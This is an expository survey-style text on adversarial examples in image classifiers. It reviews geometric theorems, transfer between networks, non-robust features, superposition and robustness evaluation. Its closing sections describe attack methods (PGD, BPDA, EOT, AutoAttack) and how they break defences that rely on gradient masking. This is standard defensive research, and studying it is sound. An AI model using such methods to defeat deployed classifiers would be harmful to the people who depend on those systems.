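For η = 2L, this is 83%. If pictures are rescaled to be on average as long as their latent vectors, a typical picture has a length of about √d. So with L = 1 and d = 10,000, a change of 2% of the picture's length is enough to fool any classifier on most images. With d = 100, the figure is 20%, which is no longer small. The formula doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

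Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, worked directly with pixel values between 0 and 1. They assumed that no image is too much more probable than it would be if images were spread evenly over all possible pixel values. U is the largest such ratio within a class. If the classifier assigns that class at most half of the space, a random image from the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance ε with probability at least

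1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

This version follows *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, which corrects a mistake in the original statement. For a class spread evenly over half of the space, U is 2, and ε = 1 gives 98.6%. A distance of 1 is tiny compared with the distance between two random ImageNet-sized images, which is about 158.

The guarantee depends heavily on U. Suppose only that no image in a class has a pixel in the top 1% of the brightness range. In 150,528 dimensions, U is then at least 0.99 to the power of −150,528, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 22. Tramèr and colleagues showed that a change of that size can replace a small object in a photograph. The guarantee is even weaker for the max norm. Shafahi and colleagues found that it is vacuous for high-dimensional images at realistic budgets, except in special cases, and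 showed that it can't be improved much.

Unlike the result for spheres, these two theorems apply even to a classifier that makes no errors, because any change in the label it assigns counts. If the classes touch, some small changes to an image also change its correct label. Such a theorem can therefore show that the classes lie close together without showing that the classifier is wrong.

### Whether real images satisfy the assumptions

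The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues applies to people, since people are classifiers too. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if people give stable answers under small changes, as they mostly do, then a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space can't describe natural images. Their experiments used generators with 100 latent dimensions, where the theorem doesn't conflict with people's stability.

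The table compares their limit with measured distances, all as percentages of the average length of a picture. For a quarter of the pictures, there must be a change no larger than the distance in the "limit" column that gives the picture a different label. The other columns show the distances at which a quarter of the pictures did get a different label, both when the changed picture had to be one the generator can produce and when any change was allowed.

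| Dataset and network | Limit | Generator's pictures only | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, ResNet-101 | 36% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 10% | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet trained on adversarial examples | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network fails at distances 500 times shorter than the theorem requires. The estimate of the generator's smoothness is cautious, so the true limit may be lower than 10%, but this kind of geometry still explains little of the network's weakness.

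The 2026 study that corrected Shafahi's formula tested the formula's assumption about U. It used photographs of vegetable seeds and food, and AI-generated pictures, at several resolutions, and measured the smallest box, aligned with the data, that held all the pictures of a class. For the seeds, the box was as small as if each value could use only 45% of its range at 32 by 32 pixels, and 5% at 96 by 96. The boxes may be too small, because most of the pictures were altered copies of a few hundred originals per class. But the formula fails by a huge margin. At 32 by 32 pixels, it would guarantee adversarial examples only for an average squared change per value above 0.25, which is more than the difference between two images of random noise, while attacks needed an average squared change of between a millionth and a ten-thousandth.

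Yet attacks did get easier as resolution rose. For one classifier, the average squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the seed photographs fell tenfold between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. This doesn't establish the geometric explanation, because Shafahi and colleagues had already shown that higher resolution alone need not make classifiers easier to fool. They enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness, relative to the image's length as a vector, stays the same. Ordinary networks still became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which suggests that the cause lies in how they learn. Networks trained on adversarial examples were consistent with the theorem, and withstood changes twice as long when the digits were twice as wide.

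Another experiment compared MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072. The networks were far easier to fool on CIFAR-10 despite the similar number of dimensions, so the variety of the pictures matters more than the number of pixels.

### Measuring concentration directly

A more direct test is to look for a set of possible errors that has few images near it. Gilmer and colleagues tried this on MNIST with a half-space facing the direction in which the digits vary most. The half-space contains 1% of the digits, and its average distance from a digit is 6.59. A convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. So a classifier could in principle keep its errors about five times as far away, even without making fewer of them.

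In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a general method for measuring concentration from sample images. For the max norm, they group the most densely packed training images into clusters, draw a box around each cluster and treat everything outside the boxes as errors. They adjust the boxes so that the errors cover a chosen share of the images while as few other images as possible lie within the perturbation budget of an error. They then use test images to measure how much the error set grows when it is expanded by that budget. The table compares these sets with adversarially trained networks that have similar error rates.

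| Dataset and budget | Constructed set, before → after attack | Trained network, before → after attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.35% → 8.28% | 1.20% → 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 14.22% → 29.21% | 12.70% → 52.96% |

On MNIST, the network's result is close to the constructed set's. On CIFAR-10, concentration can't explain the gap between 29% and 53%. It may not explain the 29% either, because a better search could find a set that grows less. But nobody has trained a classifier whose errors lie in the constructed set, and doing so may be very hard.

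*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that a later method using half-spaces gave more accurate estimates and strengthened the conclusion that concentration explains only a small part of the vulnerability. It also argues that an estimate of the limit has to take labels into account, because a good classifier is unlikely to make all its mistakes on a set of images that people label consistently, even if small perturbations of other images would rarely reach that set. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also notes the gap between the estimated limits and the performance of existing networks.

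### What the theorems rule out

On data that fill a high-dimensional space, no architecture or training method can keep errors far from most inputs without reducing the error rate. Gilmer and colleagues add that on such data a detector can't rely on signs of tampering, because most ordinary errors are also close to a correctly labelled input. The only defence is then to reduce the error rate, which moves errors away from inputs only slowly.

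The theorems leave robustness possible when the classes occupy small, well-separated regions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* describes a proof by Pal and colleagues that a robust classifier exists under a strict version of this condition. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects to concentration arguments because, if a class's images sat well inside a compact region, most of them would be far from any boundary. A classifier could also leave most of the space unlabelled. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker could then push images into the unlabelled part, which makes the classifier less useful but doesn't produce a wrong label.

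Shafahi and colleagues called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents concentration of measure as a warning about geometry and says it is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### Directions that the data do not use

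Natural images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 98 of 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 216 for 95%. This weakens the concentration argument, which needs data that fill the space, but it suggests another geometric cause, which is that a network can't learn from its training examples how to behave in directions in which they never vary.

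Melamed and colleagues proved this for networks with one hidden layer, trained on data that lie exactly in a flat subspace. Each training step changes a hidden unit's weights by a combination of the training inputs, so the change lies within the subspace. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting values. This part doesn't affect accuracy on real data, because those inputs multiply it by zero. But random networks are easy to fool, and these weights act like one as soon as an attacker moves the input off the subspace.

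Suppose the space has d dimensions, the data leave ℓ of them unused, and k of the m hidden units are active for a given input. With high probability, the gradient at right angles to the data has a length of at least

√(kℓ / (2md))

With half the units active and CIFAR-10's 98 directions, this is about 0.49. An input with entries of size 1 has length 55, so moving it by a small fraction of that length can change the output substantially.

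A large gradient doesn't guarantee that the label will flip, so a second theorem constructs a perturbation that flips it. This theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) ln(m²d). With CIFAR-10's numbers, that allows at most eight hidden units, far fewer than any practical network has. The images also lie only approximately in the subspace, since the other 2,974 directions hold 10% of the variance. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for its strength in real networks. Smaller starting weights, or a strong enough penalty on large weights during training, shrink the leftover part. Melamed and colleagues proved that both improve robustness in their setting, and their experiments suggest that the effect extends to deeper networks.

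*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir and Melamed, 2021) describes a similar process for curved data. Early in training, the boundary moves close to the thin sheet on which the images lie. It then bends slightly around the training examples, forming shallow dimples that put each one on the correct side. The shortest way across the boundary is straight off the sheet, which would explain why adversarial perturbations are small and look like noise rather than the target class. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary is similar in that it also lies close to the data, but it is linear.

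Fawzi and colleagues' measurements support the idea that adversarial changes move pictures off the data. The changes needed to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were about 30 times larger when the altered picture had to be one that the generator could produce. For a network trained on adversarial examples, they were about 4 times larger. The generator is a crude model of natural images, so some pictures it cannot produce may still be natural. In the two-spheres experiment, all the errors were on the spheres, so adversarial examples do not have to lie off the data.

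Salvatore and colleagues (2026) measured the effective dimension of the set of images to which a network gives a class more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by gradient ascent from random noise, one of the methods for making fooling images. They then calculated the participation ratio, which equals k when the variance is shared equally among k directions. The ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for the real pictures of a class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower ratios, but even the most robust network had a ratio of about 250.

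The proposed explanation is that a set with so many dimensions passes close to every image. In a simplified model with randomly placed ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to 50 as the dimension of the ellipsoid rises. The model therefore reproduces the trend but not the size of the perturbations, since a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10 needed an average of only 0.17. The sampling method may also produce part of the result. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, the samples are still nearly noise, which varies in every direction. A high participation ratio may then result from the network's sensitivity rather than cause it.

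## Why one perturbation fools many networks

An adversarial perturbation made for one network often fools another with different weights, a different design or different training data. Researchers call this transfer, and any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for it. If adversarial examples came from quirks of one network's training, a second network with different quirks would usually label the altered picture correctly. The geometric arguments can explain why any classifier has errors close to most pictures, but not why two classifiers should have them in the same places.

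### The first measurements

Szegedy and colleagues altered MNIST digits to fool each of their six small models, then tested each set of altered digits on the other five. The table shows the error rates for four of the models.

| Digits altered to fool | Distortion | Linear, weak penalty | Linear, strong penalty | Two layers of 200 units | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model (unaltered) | 0 | 6.7% | 21.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
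| Linear, weak penalty | 0.062 | 100% | 22.7% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, strong penalty | 0.14 | 71.9% | 100% | 47% | 34.4% |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.065 | 38.2% | 23.8% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder features | 0.086 | 23.4% | 24.8% | 6.6% | 100% |

The altered digits also fooled other models, but unevenly. Digits altered to fool the weakly penalised linear model caused few errors in the others. Those altered to fool the strongly penalised one transferred best, partly because the changes were more than twice as large. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because the 200-unit network misclassified few digits even under random noise twice as large as those changes.

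These models had all learned from the same digits. To remove that overlap, the team split the training set in half. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half, and a third, with the same design as the first, on the other. They then altered test digits to fool the first network and measured the other two networks' errors on them.

| Change to the test digits | Different design, same data | Same design, different data |
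|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Adversarial, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The shortest perturbation only just crosses the first network's boundary, so another network with a slightly different boundary can still classify the digit correctly. This is probably why enlarging the perturbations moderately made so much difference. Sharing training data mattered more here than sharing a design, but even when the networks had no training digits in common, the enlarged perturbations caused about sixteen times as many errors as noise of the same size.

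### Pockets or broad regions

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets", scattered as densely as the rational numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that this makes transfer hard to explain. If the errors lay only at very precise points, we would not expect a second network to misclassify the same ones, let alone give them the same wrong label.

On the linear account, the direction of the change matters more than the exact point it reaches. Any change that points partly along the gradient of the loss will fool the network if it is large enough, so adversarial examples fill broad, continuous regions. One image of a 4 stayed misclassified over a wide range of step sizes, which fits this account. Two networks therefore need only roughly similar gradients to share adversarial examples.

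Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks also agree on the wrong label because they all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training data. They made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and compared its wrong labels with those of two shallow models. Softmax regression, which is linear, chose the same label 54.6% of the time, and an RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. Much of that gap arises because the RBF network makes fewer mistakes. When both models in a pair were wrong, softmax regression matched the maxout network's label 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network matched it 54.3% of the time. Picking one of the nine wrong digits at random would match it 11% of the time.

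The high figure for softmax regression supports the linear account. The RBF network's 54.3% is harder to explain this way, because that network was meant to be the nonlinear contrast. Goodfellow and colleagues reply that it behaves partly linearly, since it matches softmax regression's label about as often. They accept that linearity doesn't explain every shared mistake. Some of the agreement may arise because certain digits look alike. A 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0, so any two classifiers that misread a 4 will tend to misread it in the same way.

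### Ensembles, fooling images and universal perturbations

Goodfellow and colleagues found that averaging twelve maxout networks gave little protection against adversarial perturbations, even though averaging should cancel out the quirks of individual networks. This suggests that the networks shared the same weakness. They differed only in the random choices made during training. At a max-norm budget of 0.25, perturbations designed against the whole ensemble caused 91.1% error, compared with 89.4% for a single network. Perturbations designed against just one member still caused 87.9% error in the ensemble.

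Fooling images also transfer between networks. Nguyen and colleagues evolved 1,000 patterned images for AlexNet and another 1,000 for GoogLeNet. AlexNet gave 20.7% of GoogLeNet's images the same label as GoogLeNet did, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's label on 17.3% of AlexNet's images. With 1,000 classes, random agreement would be about 0.1%. The label transfers much better than the extreme confidence does. Two ImageNet networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, gave the same label to 64.4% of images, but both were at least 99% confident in the shared label for only 6.1%.

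Their search could also fool several networks at once. It evolved images against the average output of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image with at least 90% confidence, and the median confidence was 65.2%.

The same perturbation can also work on many pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single, barely visible changes that make a network mislabel most photographs. Their method, as described in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), goes through a set of pictures. For each one, it uses an ordinary attack to find the extra change needed to fool the network, adds that change to the running total and keeps the total within a size limit. It repeats this until the network mislabels a chosen share of the pictures. About 2,000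 training pictures are enough for a perturbation that fools a network at least half the time, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

These perturbations also worked well on networks other than the one used to make them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that a network's boundaries near different pictures have related shapes. Isolated pockets would not let one fixed change fool a network on many pictures, since the change would have to land in a separate pocket for each.

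More recent work shows that transfer depends heavily on the pair of networks. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), perturbations made on ordinary networks transferred mainly to close relatives, such as from a small EfficientNet to a large one. Perturbations made on adversarially trained networks transferred more widely, perhaps because those networks rely on more meaningful parts of the image. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that shared design mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. A perturbation may therefore fail to transfer because the attacker picked the wrong source network, even if the target is not robust.

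### Patterns that predict the label

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offered a rival explanation. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. Networks learn these patterns because they improve accuracy, and an attacker can change them with a tiny perturbation. Because the patterns are in the data, different networks tend to learn the same ones, which would explain transfer.

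"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every picture. A feature that meets only the first condition is useful but non-robust. For example, if the average is 0.3 and a permitted change can always shift f by 0.5 in either direction, the attacker can bring the average down to −0.2, so that the feature points to the wrong class on average.

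Ordinary training does not discourage the use of such features. Suppose one measurement averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and a second, independent measurement averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Used alone, the first gives 84% accuracy and the second gives 97.7%, because the second varies so little within each class. The most accurate linear classifier gives the second measurement 40 times the weight of the first and gets 98.7% right. A change of 0.125 is enough to flip its answer on an average input, while a classifier that uses only the first measurement would require a change of 1.

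Ilyas and colleagues analysed two normally distributed classes and traced the vulnerability to a mismatch between the L2 norm and the distances that matter for telling the classes apart. This resembles Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, but here the tilt comes from useful information rather than overfitting.

### Training on the wrong labels

The main evidence is an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They trained an ordinary network, then used it to alter every training picture slightly so that the network gave the picture a chosen wrong label. They replaced the picture's correct label with that wrong one, so a picture that anyone would call a cat might be labeled "deer". They then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

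One version used random wrong labels, so the visible content of a picture gave almost no clue to its label. In the other, the wrong label depended on the original class, so every cat might be labelled "deer". This made the visible content misleading, because a network that learned from it would classify ordinary cats as deer.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
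|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new network recognised many cats, although it had never seen one correctly labelled. It must have learned patterns that the perturbations share and that also occur in ordinary pictures, so the perturbations are not meaningless noise.

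In a companion experiment, the team tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training picture, they adjusted an unrelated picture until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded the same way to both. An ordinary network trained on the adjusted pictures had good accuracy and some resistance to attack. When they used an ordinary network to make the adjustments, the resistance almost disappeared.

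"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether transfer is linked to shared features by training five network designs on the fixed wrong-label pictures made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples after normal training. Five designs is a small sample, but the result is hard to explain if transfer has nothing to do with shared features.

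### The replies

The online journal Distill published several responses. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that perturbing a picture towards "deer" may add faint but visible deer features, which the new network could learn. To measure this, Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten features, all provably robust to small changes. With the random wrong labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures, so robust features explain some of that result. Goh calls the figure a weak lower bound. With the fixed wrong labels, it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The experiment with fixed labels is therefore the stronger evidence, despite its lower accuracy.

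Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial perturbations contain no useful features. The attack pushes the target network towards the wrong label while keeping ten other networks on the correct one. It minimises

loss(target network, wrong label) + average loss(ten other networks, correct label)

Anything that all the networks share would also mislead the ten other networks, so the search has to find something specific to the target. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed wrong-label experiment on CIFAR-10 with these perturbations, shifting each label to the next class. The table compares them with standard perturbations at a budget of 8/255.

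| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network's accuracy on correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New network's accuracy on shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The lower half of the table describes networks trained on the altered pictures. With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned to call cats "deer", as expected from the visible content. Adversarial examples can therefore be just bugs, even though a standard attack mostly finds perturbations with useful content.

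Nakkiran also built a dataset of all-black and all-white pictures with a little pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a linear classifier can withstand any change up to 0.9. When a ResNet was trained until it fitted nearly all 10,000 examples, including the mislabeled ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its classification of almost every test picture. The network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data. Overfitting to the wrong labels had therefore caused the weakness, without any subtle patterns in the data.

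Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never claimed that useful features were the only cause. They noted that the perturbations without useful features did not transfer between networks, which seems to strengthen their account of transfer. Non-robust features are therefore a good explanation of why adversarial examples transfer, but only a partial explanation of why they exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps this distinction and calls examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights "adversarial bugs".

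Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to answer. For every robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that has the same value on all real pictures and differs only on other inputs. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under the definition, so having them doesn't distinguish one dataset from another. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the formal definition and the intuitive idea, but argue that their experiments show something stronger, because a network trained on features constructed this way wouldn't do well on ordinary pictures.

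### Whether the features are useful for anything else

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features help with learning tasks other than predicting labels. Using methods like those of Ilyas and colleagues, they made one dataset that kept the robust features and another that kept the non-robust ones. They trained networks on each dataset in four ways: supervised learning, which predicts labels; contrastive learning, which matches differently altered copies of the same picture; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion modelling, which removes noise. They then tested how well a linear classifier could label pictures from what each network had learned.

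The table shows each method's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, as a percentage of its accuracy with the original pictures.

| Learning task | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | 88.0% | 64.5% |
| Diffusion model | 86.1% | 14.1% |
| Contrastive learning | 77.5% | 7.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the worst result across all four tasks was 79.1% for robust features and 30.7% for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained on different tasks, even when the networks had the same design, though they transferred well between supervised networks of different designs.

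Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one learning task. This doesn't refute the wrong-label experiment, which tested only how well the features predict labels, but it narrows the explanation of transfer. Networks share adversarial examples when they have learned similar things from the data, and what they learn depends on the training task as well as the data.

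The team also retested the claim that robust features are enough to make a network robust. A supervised network trained on such features kept about 12% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at a perturbation budget of 4/255. In the worst of the other learning tasks, accuracy fell to almost zero. Removing non-robust features from the data therefore leaves most of the vulnerability in place.

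*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are mixed up with meaningful ones, so a perturbation can look like noise and still be related to the target class. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that useful non-robust features are common in medical images too. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead standard networks on unaltered photographs, and identifies a set of test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones.

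### Features that share the same neurons

A newer proposal looks inside the network. Suppose a layer has n neurons and represents each feature as a direction in the n-dimensional space of their outputs. No more than n directions can all be at right angles to one another. A network in superposition stores more features than that, so their directions have to overlap. If feature i has direction v_i, with length 1, and activity a_i, then reading off feature j gives

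a_j + the sum of a_i × (v_i·v_j) over all other features i

A feature's reading includes the summed interference from other features that overlap with it. This sum stays small on an ordinary picture because most features are inactive. An attacker can activate many features slightly so that their effects add up. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, raising each of those by 0.2 adds 1 to its reading. This is the linear argument applied to overlapping features instead of pixels.

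*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* tested the idea in a toy model that squeezes 100 features through 20 units and reconstructs them. The model stores more features when each is active less often. Vulnerability rose with the number stored, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number stored. The average overlap between features in ordinary models was about twice that in robust ones.

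Nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in a real network, so the evidence there is indirect. The same study used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's output using a small number of active features. The approximations were more accurate for adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks than for an ordinary one, as expected if the robust networks had less overlap between features. Pictures altered by a many-step attack also activated 2.8 times as many features in the network's last stage as clean pictures did.

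In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the idea to predict transfer. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence, so they can recalculate it after any perturbation. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. With fewer dimensions, adversarial examples appeared, and the attacks closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps.

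They then varied how often evidence for different classes occurred together. When the classes were uncorrelated, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the classes in pairs raised the transfer rate to 33%. A pattern of correlations linking all the classes made the arrangements nearly identical, and 98% of attacks transferred. So the structure of the data can make separately trained networks share weaknesses, even when the perturbation exploits the way the networks store features rather than a faint pattern in the input.

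Results on photographs are less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output, then compared each attack's effect on the uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The network with two dimensions was also only 59% accurate. Strong penalties on large weights produced a similar effect without a narrow layer, by making the network use fewer dimensions. These results show that overlap can shape attacks, but ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are easy to fool even when they have more than enough dimensions for ten classes. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

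In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to combine this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. In a toy model with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training dropped exactly the weak ones, which left fewer features to overlap. But the weak features were 30 times smaller than the strong ones, so an attack could easily overwhelm them, and the model's design nearly guaranteed the result. Real networks have no known list of robust and non-robust features to check the result against.

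Studies of adversarial training in real networks have estimated the number of stored features in different ways and found different trends, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). The survey describes it as an open question whether reducing overlap in a network of fixed size would make it more robust without making it less accurate.

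## How robustness is measured, and how robust discriminative networks have become

A failed attack proves little about a classifier and gives no bound on the smallest harmful change, because the search may have missed the adversarial examples. The two-pixel classifier from earlier labels a picture "cat" when 3a + 4b − 3.3 is positive, and the picture (0.6, 0.5) scores 0.5. An attacker who changes only b must lower it by 0.125 to flip the label, so this attack fails at a max-norm budget of 0.1. An attacker who lowers both values needs to lower each by only 0.5 / 7, or about 0.071, which is within the budget. A successful attack like this one gives an upper bound on the smallest harmful change.

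### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. The true figure would count only images for which no change within the budget causes an error. Since any attack can miss changes that cause errors, the measured figure is at least as high as the true one.

Robust accuracy depends on the norm and budget that limit the perturbation. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, describe a vision transformer that labels 95.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Under the same set of attacks, its robust accuracy is 91.7% at a max-norm budget of 2/255, 72.0% at 8/255 and 73.7% at an L2 budget of 0.5.

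The choice of attack also matters. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained one network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10 to resist attack, then tested each against increasingly strong attacks. Their main tool was projected gradient descent (PGD). The table shows the networks' accuracy under these attacks.

| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
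|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 40 steps (MNIST) or 7 steps (CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps (MNIST) or 20 steps (CIFAR-10) | 91.8% | 45.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps from 20 starting points | 89.3% | – |

### Projected gradient descent

PGD starts from a random point within the budget, which means shifting each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε. It computes the input gradient there and moves every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss:

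x_new = x + α × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

In the projection step, the attack moves any value that is more than ε from the original back to a distance of ε, and keeps every value between 0 and 1. Then it computes a new gradient and repeats.

Suppose a pixel value is 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and the step is 0.01. If the random start moves the value to 0.51 and its gradient stays positive, the value rises to 0.52 and then to 0.53, the most the budget allows. If changes to other pixels reverse the sign of its gradient, the value moves back down. The fast gradient sign method can't reverse a pixel's direction because it uses only one gradient. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255, enough to move a value most of the way from one end of the allowed range to the other.

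A single run can end at a poor local maximum, so attackers often repeat the search from several random starts and count a picture as robust only if every run fails. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of a few test pictures. The runs ended in different places, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Later tests of their CIFAR-10 network support this, since a stronger set of attacks lowered its accuracy only to 44.0%.

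### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

The conjecture does not help against gradient masking, which made the saturated sigmoid network of Brendel and Bethge look robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argued in 2018 that gradient masking in general gives "a false sense of security". Their paper popularised two remedies that let the attacker recover a usable gradient.

One remedy, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), handles steps that have no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so no gradient gets back to the pixels. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but computes the gradient by pretending that rounding leaves its input unchanged, which is roughly true. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still points in a useful direction.

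The other remedy is for defences that make random choices, such as adding noise to the picture or shifting it. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. The attacker therefore averages the loss over K draws, ω₁ to ω_K, and follows the gradient of the average:

average loss = (1/K) × [loss(x, ω₁) + … + loss(x, ω_K)]

This method, expectation over transformation (EOT), finds changes that work for most random draws. Huang and colleagues used it to retest a 2025 defence that classifies pictures from the internal features of a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise. The defence relied heavily on randomness, and its robust accuracy dropped substantially in the retest.

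BPDA and EOT are building blocks for adaptive attacks, which researchers design for the particular defence they are testing. Designing one takes skill and time, and the result depends on who designed it, so it is hard to compare hundreds of networks fairly with adaptive attacks.

### AutoAttack and its blind spots

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and a third searches for the nearest decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches of the image and uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients don't stop it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

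RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. It lists the lowest accuracy found for each network. As Huang and colleagues explain, it excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop when classifying, because adaptive attacks often break them and testing them properly takes a lot of computation.

Even so, AutoAttack sometimes overestimates robust accuracy. Three RobustBench entries add a component to an already robust network. The component is either MeanSparse, which removes small variations in the network's internal features, or a block that works like a differential equation. The last column of the table shows accuracy under BPDA for MeanSparse, and under an attack transferred from the original network for the differential equation block.

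| Addition | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 record network | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| Differential equation block | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

Every apparent gain became a small loss. The additions had made the networks harder to attack with AutoAttack, but not harder to fool.

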